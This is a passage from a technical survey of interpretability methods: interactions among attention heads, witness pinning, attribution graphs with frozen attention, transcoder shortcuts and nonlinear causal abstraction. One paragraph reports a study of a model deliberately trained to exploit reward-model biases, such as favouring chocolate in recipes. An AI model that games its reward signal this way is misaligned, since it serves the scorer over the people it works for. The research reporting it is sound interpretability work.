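Mueller recommends combining noising, which corrupts a component in a clean run, with denoising, which restores it in a corrupted run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination to classify a circuit's connections by how they combine at the component that receives them. The table is based on the paper's toy transformer, in which A contributes 1 and B contributes 1 (or 1.5 in the ADDER gate).

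| Gate | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising finds AND connections but misses OR connections, denoising does the reverse, and both find ADDER connections. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, as it was for single heads in the indirect object circuit.

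A greedy search, which removes connections one after another, recovers one connection from a gate that its patching direction would otherwise miss. Fast gradient-based estimates recover none, because they score each connection as if all the others stayed unchanged.

Chen and colleagues search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, with the same number of connections in each. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. The equal sizes matter because a much larger noising circuit, for example, would contain extra ADDER connections that the comparison would mislabel as AND.

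The combined search was tested with three search methods on GPT-2 small and three tasks. For circuits of the same size, removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone. Repeated runs also produced more similar circuits. With circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep, by 22 for greedy search and by 5 for the gradient estimate.

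Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour significantly better. Their theory explains this result: a circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to produce the right output, but it must include all of them for its removal to stop the behaviour.

In the indirect object circuit, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while OR gates joined heads with the same function. For instance, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head through an OR gate, which suggests that these induction heads can replace one another.

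The three labels do not cover every interaction, although Chen and colleagues say that any circuit can be built from these gates. If the output is 1 when A and B are equal, noising A and denoising A both change it by 1, so the method would label the connection ADDER. It misses the interaction of +2 because it uses the size of each change but not its direction. The method also compares each connection with everything else in the network, so an OR label does not show which other connection could take its place.

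### Pinning witnesses

To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw has an effect of 1. If we instead hold fixed the fact that Suzy's rock hit, Billy's throw has no effect. In the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular event, the fixed variable is called a witness.

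Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to language models. They patch a set of components M with activations from an alternative prompt, a′, while running the model on the original prompt, a. At the same time, they pin some later components, W, to their values on a, and everything else recomputes. The score is

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M;W}=Y(a)-Y\big(a,\,M(a'),\,W(a)\big).$$

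The pinned components cannot compensate for the damage to M. Researchers rarely know which components would compensate, so the full method averages this score over many choices of W.

In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, pinning reversed the ranking of two groups of heads. The name movers' score rose from 0.14 to 1.16, while the backup name movers' score fell from 0.74 to 0.60.

The score of 0.14 is the right one for predicting what happens when the name movers fail, because the backups will respond in the real network. The pinned score is more useful for finding out which heads produce the behavior when nothing has failed.

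Pinning later heads blocks any repair, but it also blocks the useful effects that early heads often have through them. If a researcher pins every later head, an induction head can affect the output only directly or through the feed-forward layers. It may then look unimportant even though the name movers depend on the information it supplies.

### Learning which sets to score

Patching a primary component and its backup together also reveals their joint effect, without pinning. For example, we can add an idle fourth unit to the majority-vote network from the section on approximate abstraction. Patching any one unit has no effect, so single-unit scores can't distinguish the three voting units from the idle one. Patching two units together changes the output if both are voting units.

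We can score each unit by the average effect of the pairs that include it, minus the average effect of the pairs that don't. A voting unit appears in three pairs, two of which change the output. One of the three pairs without it also changes the output, so its score is 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. The idle unit's score is 0 − 1 = −1. The ranking is right, but the scores are hard to interpret because a unit with no effect does not score zero.

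Sampling enough sets to score every head this way is too slow for large models. The method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call JuntaLearner instead learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head a trainable number, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and patch the k heads with the highest totals.
3. Measure the effect on the output, and adjust the numbers so that heads in high-scoring sets become more likely to be chosen.
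4. Repeat, reducing k in stages.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the default set sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. A large set is likely to include both a component and its backup, and smaller sets help to separate the important components from those that scored well only because of others in their set. The final ranking sums the adjustments from all steps, after limiting the influence of any single step. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these limits as engineering choices, and they have not proved that the ranking matches the score they define.

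The tests of JuntaLearner covered five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched. "Faithfulness" measures how much remains when everything else is patched. "Net" is the kill score minus the average damage to the model's performance on other tasks. Each score in the table is an average over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits. MAttr is a rival method that learns its ranking by patching everything outside the circuit.

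| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

When JuntaLearner uses one setting per model, it only matches exact single-head scoring on average, though its worst net score is better. Its lead is larger in the first row partly because that row reports the best result from 24 to 76 configurations for each task and model. On GPT-2 small, single-head scoring and a simple gradient estimate came within a few hundredths of JuntaLearner on nearly every comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner's default settings beat the attribution baselines on all three measures.

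Witness pinning helped less than the GPT-2 reversal might suggest. The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses. According to a statistical model fitted to the training runs, pinning every eligible witness lowers all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raises the net score by an estimated 0.7 standard deviations but lowers kill by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5. Settings with pinned witnesses still had the best net score on all five Qwen3 tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions.

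The evidence for shrinking sets is more consistent but still modest. Training on them beat training on single heads in all nine combinations of model and measure, by an estimated 0.4 to 0.9 standard deviations. These results suggest that, at least on these tasks, interactions distort the scores of individual heads more than they impair the choice of a good circuit.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

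Scores for pairs of components can also miss an interaction among three components. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Knowing the state of one or two switches doesn't help predict the output, but the states of all three determine it. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that some standard pair scores are zero here. Other pair scores spread the three-way effect across the pairs as values of plus or minus 1/4, which a reader could mistake for real pairwise interactions.

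They propose three numbers for each part. Start with the part's gain, meaning how much it improves the result when added to a particular set of other working parts. Let π be its gain when none of the others work, and let U be its smallest gain over all sets. Then

$$R=\pi-U,\qquad S=\text{largest gain}-\pi.$$

U, R and S are the part's unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Each switch in the example has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2, because it helps only when the other two are known.

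Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from GPT-2's indirect object circuit. They ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of working and ablated heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average on other sentences.

| Head | Role | Restored alone (π) | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
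| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

L9H9 and L4H11 score close to zero when restored alone, yet each improves the logit difference by about half a point in its best context. L10H0 is slightly harmful alone but improves the logit difference by 0.78 in its best context. A search that scored these heads one at a time from this starting point would discard all three.

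A head's scores depend, though, on the starting point and on which other heads are analyzed. In the earlier study, which started with all 144 heads set to their activations on a corrupted prompt, L9H9 had the highest denoising score of any head. Within this framework, L8H6's score on its own falls from 0.47 to 0.02 when the analysis covers 26 heads instead of ten, while its synergy rises from 1.35 to 2.57. This is probably because the larger analysis ablates more of the heads that L8H6 works through.

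The names "redundancy" (R) and "synergy" (S) can also be misleading. R and S can never be negative, because π always lies between the smallest gain and the largest. Each of the ten heads has 512 contexts, and the largest of 512 noisy measurements tends to be too high, so a small positive S is weak evidence of synergy. L9H6 has an R of 1.37, but the head becomes harmful in its worst context, not merely redundant.

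For pairs of heads, Aghilar and colleagues report the strongest positive and negative interactions across all contexts. Induction and S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, which fits the AND relationship that other studies found. One table caption describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but the table's figures for the ten heads show more synergy than redundancy for both the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). In the 26-head analysis, redundancy is slightly higher for both groups.

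### Costs and orders of interaction

The theorem that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved for the indirect object study has separate terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of components. The methods in this section combine those terms to save runs or space.

| Method | Interactions that affect its scores | What it reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and ADDER labels | Every order, between one connection and all the rest | One label per connection | Two searches instead of one |
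| JuntaLearner | Orders up to the size of the sets | One ranking of the heads | A fixed number of runs, whatever the number of heads |
| U, R and S | Every order within the chosen set | Three numbers per head, plus scores for pairs | Doubles with each extra head if exhaustive |
| Full expansion | Every order, each separately | One term per subset | Doubles with each extra head |

None of the first three methods can identify a three-way interaction among a particular group of three heads. The gate labels, like INT for single heads, can also miss interactions of opposite sign that cancel, so a connection with two strong interactions may look additive.

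JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of runs, which saves time only in large models. On the slowest Llama task, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while scoring every head exactly took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact scoring. The U/R/S method becomes impractical much sooner as models grow if it tests every combination. Sampling combinations can miss a head's best and worst contexts, which makes U look too high and S too low.

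### Could the interactions be artefacts?

Patching can put a network into states that no input produces. Suppose two parts, A and B, each output 0 or 1 but never both output 1 on a real input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1). The neuron outputs 0 on every real input. If a researcher sets both parts to 1, it outputs 1, and the runs for the four combinations of A and B give an interaction of +1. That calculation is correct, but the interaction plays no role in the network's normal behaviour.

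Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius r. One input may put them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first activation from the first input with the second activation from the second input gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that some mixture of this kind will fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. In such a box, each activation can take any of its natural values regardless of the other's value, which is necessary for all four runs in the interaction formula to be natural.

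This objection also applies to single patches, which mix activations from two inputs too. Larger sets aren't always worse, since patching every head from the same prompt brings a network close to its ordinary run on that prompt, whereas patching half of them creates more of a mixture. Pinning witnesses adds another mismatch because it holds later heads at values that their new inputs would not produce.

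Grant and colleagues measured the problem in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks them into features), and DAS. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. The study did not test knocking out sets of heads, so it doesn't show how serious the problem is for the methods above.

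A divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can be harmful if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. In one example, a small network has a neuron that never fires on natural inputs from either of two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from class B makes the network output "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because this neuron fires. The test therefore appears to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

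A patch can also have a dormant effect, which shows up only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a separate context signal normally has to exceed 1 to produce the answer "C", but after the patch, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tests only weak context signals will not notice that the patch and the context interact.

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose applies to methods such as DAS, which learn where to intervene. They add a penalty for producing unnatural activations:

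$$L_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL}).$$

Here ĥ is the patched activation, and h_CL is the average of natural activations from inputs where the high-level variables already have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, a modified penalty reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and produced alignments that worked better on classes outside the training data.

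Researchers can't add this penalty to a search over heads without a high-level hypothesis that specifies which natural inputs to use as targets, and such inputs may not exist for the combination they want to test. An average of natural activations can also be unrepresentative. In the small network described above, both natural examples of class A give the answer "A", but the average of their activations does not. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

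They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For methods that score sets of components, comparing several kinds of replacement activation would also help, since an interaction that appears with average activations but not with activations from real prompts is more likely to be an artefact.

Aghilar and colleagues avoid the objection by defining their scores as measures of how a model responds to an intervention, not how it behaves without one. That is reasonable if someone plans to make the same intervention. For example, a developer who intends to disable two attention heads needs to know how they interact when both are off, even if no prompt ever puts the network in that state.

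## Attribution graphs: what is lost when attention is held fixed

Most of the circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attribution graph divides a network much more finely and describes how it chose one token on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges are the direct effects of features on one another. These effects don't simply add up in a transformer, because attention multiplies queries by keys and layer normalisation rescales the whole stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) therefore holds attention and normalisation fixed, so that the input to each feature is a sum of contributions.

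### Building a graph for one prompt

The method has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the outputs of the feed-forward layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers to get a replacement model.
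3. Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and fix them at those values.
4. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the original feed-forward layer, add the difference back as a constant error term.
5. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one, then prune the weak nodes and edges.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

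$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w sums every path from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The target's input, h_t, is the sum of its incoming edges, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms.

Without steps 3 and 4, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of their test prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt, but it would do so even if the transcoder were badly trained. The match is therefore no better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching outputs were for Beckers and Halpern's unrelated models.

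*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that bypasses the "Texas" step.

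### Interactions that survive as features

One nonlinear step remains in the graph: a feature is inactive unless its input exceeds a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues use addition to show what follows from this. Suppose that a feature's input, h, is a sum of separate contributions from two digits. Then for any digits x, y, z and w,

$$h(x,y)+h(z,w)=h(x,w)+h(z,y).$$

This is the interaction formula set to zero. A feature that detects a sum of 5 must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if both pairs exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must exceed it too, so the feature will also be active for a wrong sum. The model therefore can't compute a general "sum is 5" feature from separate digits in one step.

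In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, the missing step consists of "lookup table" features. One of them responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and feeds features for sums ending in 5. The graph therefore shows the interaction between the two digits as a separate node.

However, the edges do not show how a node combines its inputs. For example, two features might each contribute 3 to a third. If the third feature's threshold is 2, either input is enough to activate it (an OR), but if the threshold is 4, both are necessary (an AND). The arrows have the same weights in both cases, so a researcher has to look up the threshold or test the features separately to tell which case applies.

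### A two-feature example of frozen attention

Attribution graphs have no nodes for interactions inside attention. Suppose a head at the end of a prompt can attend to an earlier name or to one other token. The name's attention score is 3 if a query feature at the end ("an aunt's name comes next") and a key feature on the name ("name of an aunt") are both active, and 0 otherwise. The other token always scores 0. Softmax turns the two scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head adds twice the name's weight to the name's logit.

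| Query feature | Key feature | Score | Attention weight | Logit in the network | Logit with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| On | Off | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| Off | On | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| On | On | 3 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The last column is for a graph built on a prompt where both features are active. The interaction is +0.91 in the network and zero in the graph. The graph has an edge of 1.91 from the name to the output but no edge for either feature's effect on the score, so it predicts that switching off the query feature will change nothing. In the network, the logit falls to 1.00. A graph built on a prompt with only one feature active would give the name an edge of 1.00, and neither graph would explain the difference.

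Ameisen and colleagues say that this problem makes some of their graphs "essentially useless". For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which show that the model copied the word. The graph doesn't show that the model copied this word because it followed the earlier "Aunt".

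The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct option.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover much of what is missing by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Before softmax, the score is a product of the residual stream at the query position, x_q, and at the key position, x_k. If each stream is a sum of features, the product expands into

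$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each query-side feature has an activation a and a direction u, each key-side feature has an activation b and a direction v, and W_QK is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term in the sum is exactly the interaction between one query feature and one key feature, measured on the score, when each feature is either at its current activation or at zero. In the two-feature example, the only term is 3.

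A graph edge may pass through many attention heads, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to it. With transcoders, the number of possible paths through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, they use a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one attention layer.

One of their cases involves an interaction that the original graphs cannot represent. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The "Yes" traces back to a "plausible properties" feature on the word "yellow", and the "No" to a "discordant statements" feature on the word "red". Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, but the features active on that token do not differ between the two prompts in a way that explains the different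 answers.

The difference is in which heads carry the information. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention scores of what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads. The pair "banana" and "red" does the reverse. The effect of "banana" on either set of heads therefore depends on the color it is paired with, much as in the equality row of the table at the start.

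To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the query inputs of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums, such as whether 18 + 5 is 23.

A test on the "Aunt Sally" prompt also suggested that attention heads can back each other up. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the inputs to selected heads' attention scores. The model then began to predict generic aunts' names, but they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads to get this result. They suspect a Hydra effect, in which later heads begin to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Freezing attention therefore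 seems to remove an interaction between heads as well as the interactions within each one.

The repair has several limits:

- It explains scores, while the attention pattern also depends on competition between positions. In the two-feature example, raising the other token's score from 0 to 3 would cut the name's weight from 0.95 to 0.50. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to look for important competitors by hand.
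- Effects through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, because the autoencoders do not replace those layers. The edges may therefore be harder to interpret or apply only very close to the original prompt.
- Error terms can still hide the origin of a feature. In the multiple-choice case, the researchers found that heads attend to "correct answer" features, but couldn't fully trace how the model computed those features.
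- They did not study how word position affects the scores, although it should matter when a prompt contains several names.

Researchers have since tried to make attention easier to break down. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each attention layer with sparse units meant to be understandable one by one. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University has added these units to attribution graphs as a new kind of node, and users can now generate such graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

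Another approach is to fine-tune the model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution along an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the fine-tuned model than in ordinary GPT-2. A person then has fewer pairs to read, but the graph describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

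Freezing attention remains common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this for language models and notes that the direct effects are exact but omit how features influence attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to an image generator and also treats attention as constant, leaving the causes of the attention pattern to future work.

### Perturbing the original model

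An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues usually change one hand-made group of features at a time. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also changed two groups together, inhibiting "Texas" and activating "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That is good evidence that an intermediate step represents the state. To measure an interaction between the two groups, they would also need to activate "California" while leaving "Texas" unchanged.

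The results for 36 + 59 were less consistent. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to itself in the ones column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

These tests often set features to a negative multiple of their original activation instead of to zero. Ameisen and colleagues found this necessary to change the output, probably because the features capture each mechanism only partly. However, it can hide the type of interaction. In the example of the two features that each contribute 3 to a third with a threshold of 2, setting one to zero leaves an input of 3, so the third feature stays active. Reversing its sign brings the input to 0 and switches the third feature off, which makes an OR look like an AND.

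Lindsey and colleagues, for example, studied a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One such bias favours chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph for this answer, features for the biases contributed only weakly, and stronger paths to the answer did not depend on them. Negative steering on the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The steering result shows that these features can affect the answer, but not that the answer normally depends on them.

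Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, in which they ablated every feature in the graph one at a time. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another agreed fairly well with the measured effects, with a rank correlation of 0.72. However, the test compared only the sizes of the effects and included no joint ablations.

Some of the agreement is automatic. To avoid counting a feature's effect twice, the researchers fix the feed-forward outputs in a range of layers at precomputed values. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, because attention is frozen too, the direct effects in that range are almost certain to match the graph. The informative part of the test is whether later, indirect effects also match.

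The larger problem is that these perturbation tests also freeze attention. In the two-feature example, switching off the query feature would have no effect in such a test, which would appear to confirm the graph's wrong prediction. These tests can support the paths in a graph, but they can't detect interactions that work through attention scores. Kamath and colleagues' experiments can, because they let the attention patterns change.

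A further test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model after the same perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The changes differed more in size than in direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. If they are right, removing the interactions that normalisation creates introduces a measurable error.

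### When the transcoder takes a shortcut

A replacement model can also give the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a small logical network whose mechanism is known. The transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations. According to the project's LessWrong post, common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

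Suppose a network computes X = A AND B at its first layer and Y = X AND C at its second. A faithful transcoder has one feature for X and one for Y, and both are active when A, B and C are all on. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single first-layer feature that is active when all three inputs are on and writes the results of both layers. A second feature covers the case where A and B are on but C is off. At most one feature is active on any input, so the cross-layer transcoder scores better on sparsity and still reproduces every output.

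In the network, X and C have an interaction of +1 in their effect on Y. The interaction is zero in the rewritten version, because changing the first layer's output there has no effect on Y. A researcher who compared only outputs on ordinary inputs would not notice the difference.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. According to the same post, cross-layer transcoders and per-layer transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, an analogy about capitals and countries, the per-layer version shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version merges the repeated steps. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains this feedback, the graph does not show it.

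*Circuit Tracing* also allows ordinary neurons to be the parts of a replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer, and some versions added a learned correction. Every version had a substantially lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did. The paper also says that perturbing a replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original.

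### Errors, inactive features and single prompts

Error terms freeze part of the network, as fixed attention does. Each one supplies a constant input to later features and receives no input itself. In the original model, the part an error term represents could change when an earlier feature changes, but in the graph it stays the same, so any interaction through it is lost. The reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%, even with 30 million features. On one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

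The replacement score measures how much of the prompt's influence on the output bypasses error terms. For one example prompt, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the average score by another 0.04 over a version that allots a fixed number of active features to each layer. These improvements are useful, but the score is calculated with attention patterns frozen, so a graph could score 1 without explaining any of those patterns.

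The graph omits inactive features by default, although their inactivity may be what matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless features for a familiar person or a known answer suppress them. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, the graph leaves out the suppressed features, which are an important part of the explanation. The researchers found these features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works when someone already suspects what to compare.

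Each graph also describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections that hold across prompts by using the transcoder's weights directly, but many large weights connect features that are never active together. They reduced the influence of these weights by favouring pairs of features that are often active together. This tends to discard inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active alongside it.

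### Why researchers still use the graphs

The main advantage of an attribution graph is that it can suggest a mechanism nobody was looking for. The circuit studies of GPT-2 started with a task, a set of matched prompts and a list of heads to test. A graph needs only one prompt once someone has trained the transcoder, and its nodes are often recognisable concepts. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, for instance, the graph showed features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second line, which ends with that word. Changing the features at that point changed how the second line ended.

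The graphs also helped explain the model that panders to reward models' biases. Features for those biases were active whenever the model was in conversation with a user, even when the topic was unrelated. Inhibiting the features lowered the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about its own poem from about 48% to 12%.

Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Checking each case also takes a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph counts as a finding only after researchers confirm it by intervention, and that this standard does not scale. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that in a safety audit, their method would quite likely miss important computations, so failing to find a problem is only very modest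 evidence that a model is safe.

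## Random networks that pass: when the abstraction map does the computing

An abstraction map, like a replacement model, can reproduce a network's outputs through a mechanism of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) limits the map to a rotation of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rotation with more flexible functions and got near-perfect scores on language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the computation.

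### A circuit whose interaction is in the map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small circuit that shows how this can happen. The task is again hierarchical equality, which the usual algorithm solves by comparing B₁ (whether the left pair matches) with B₂ (whether the right pair matches).

In the circuit, by contrast, D₁ records whether the left pair of inputs matches, but no other part uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. D₁ and D₂ therefore don't interact in their effect on the output.

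A suitable map nevertheless finds the usual algorithm here. It reads B₁ from D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, which always gives the right value. To set B₁ and B₂, the researcher runs the map backwards:

| B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B₁ and B₂ have an interaction of +2, as the algorithm predicts. But the map produced this interaction by writing the correct answer into D₂ each time. A researcher who trusted the result would think the circuit compares the two pairs after this point, when it only copies an answer it already has.

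A rotation can't do this. Under DAS, the patched hidden state is a sum of separate contributions from the base and the sources. Let h₀₀ be the hidden state with neither variable swapped, h₁₀ and h₀₁ the states with one swapped, and h₁₁ the state with both swapped. Then

$$h_{11}-h_{10}-h_{01}+h_{00}=0$$

for any choice of inputs, so any interaction in the output must arise in the layers after the swap. (It may still arise through a pathway that is normally inactive, as Grant and colleagues showed.) With a nonlinear map, the left side can be nonzero. In the table, D₂ alone gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 before anything downstream has run.

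A rotation can't separate variables that a network stores jointly. If a network stored B₂ as the agreement between two neurons, a rotation could transfer B₂ only by swapping both neurons, along with everything else they carry. Some networks do store variables jointly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the position. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

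### Any algorithm on almost any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They allow any alignment map φ that is one-to-one and works on each layer separately. A swap applies φ to the hidden state, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those from another run, and applies the inverse, φ⁻¹. Under five assumptions, some φ makes the network pass every such swap for any algorithm that solves the same task:

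1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
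5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

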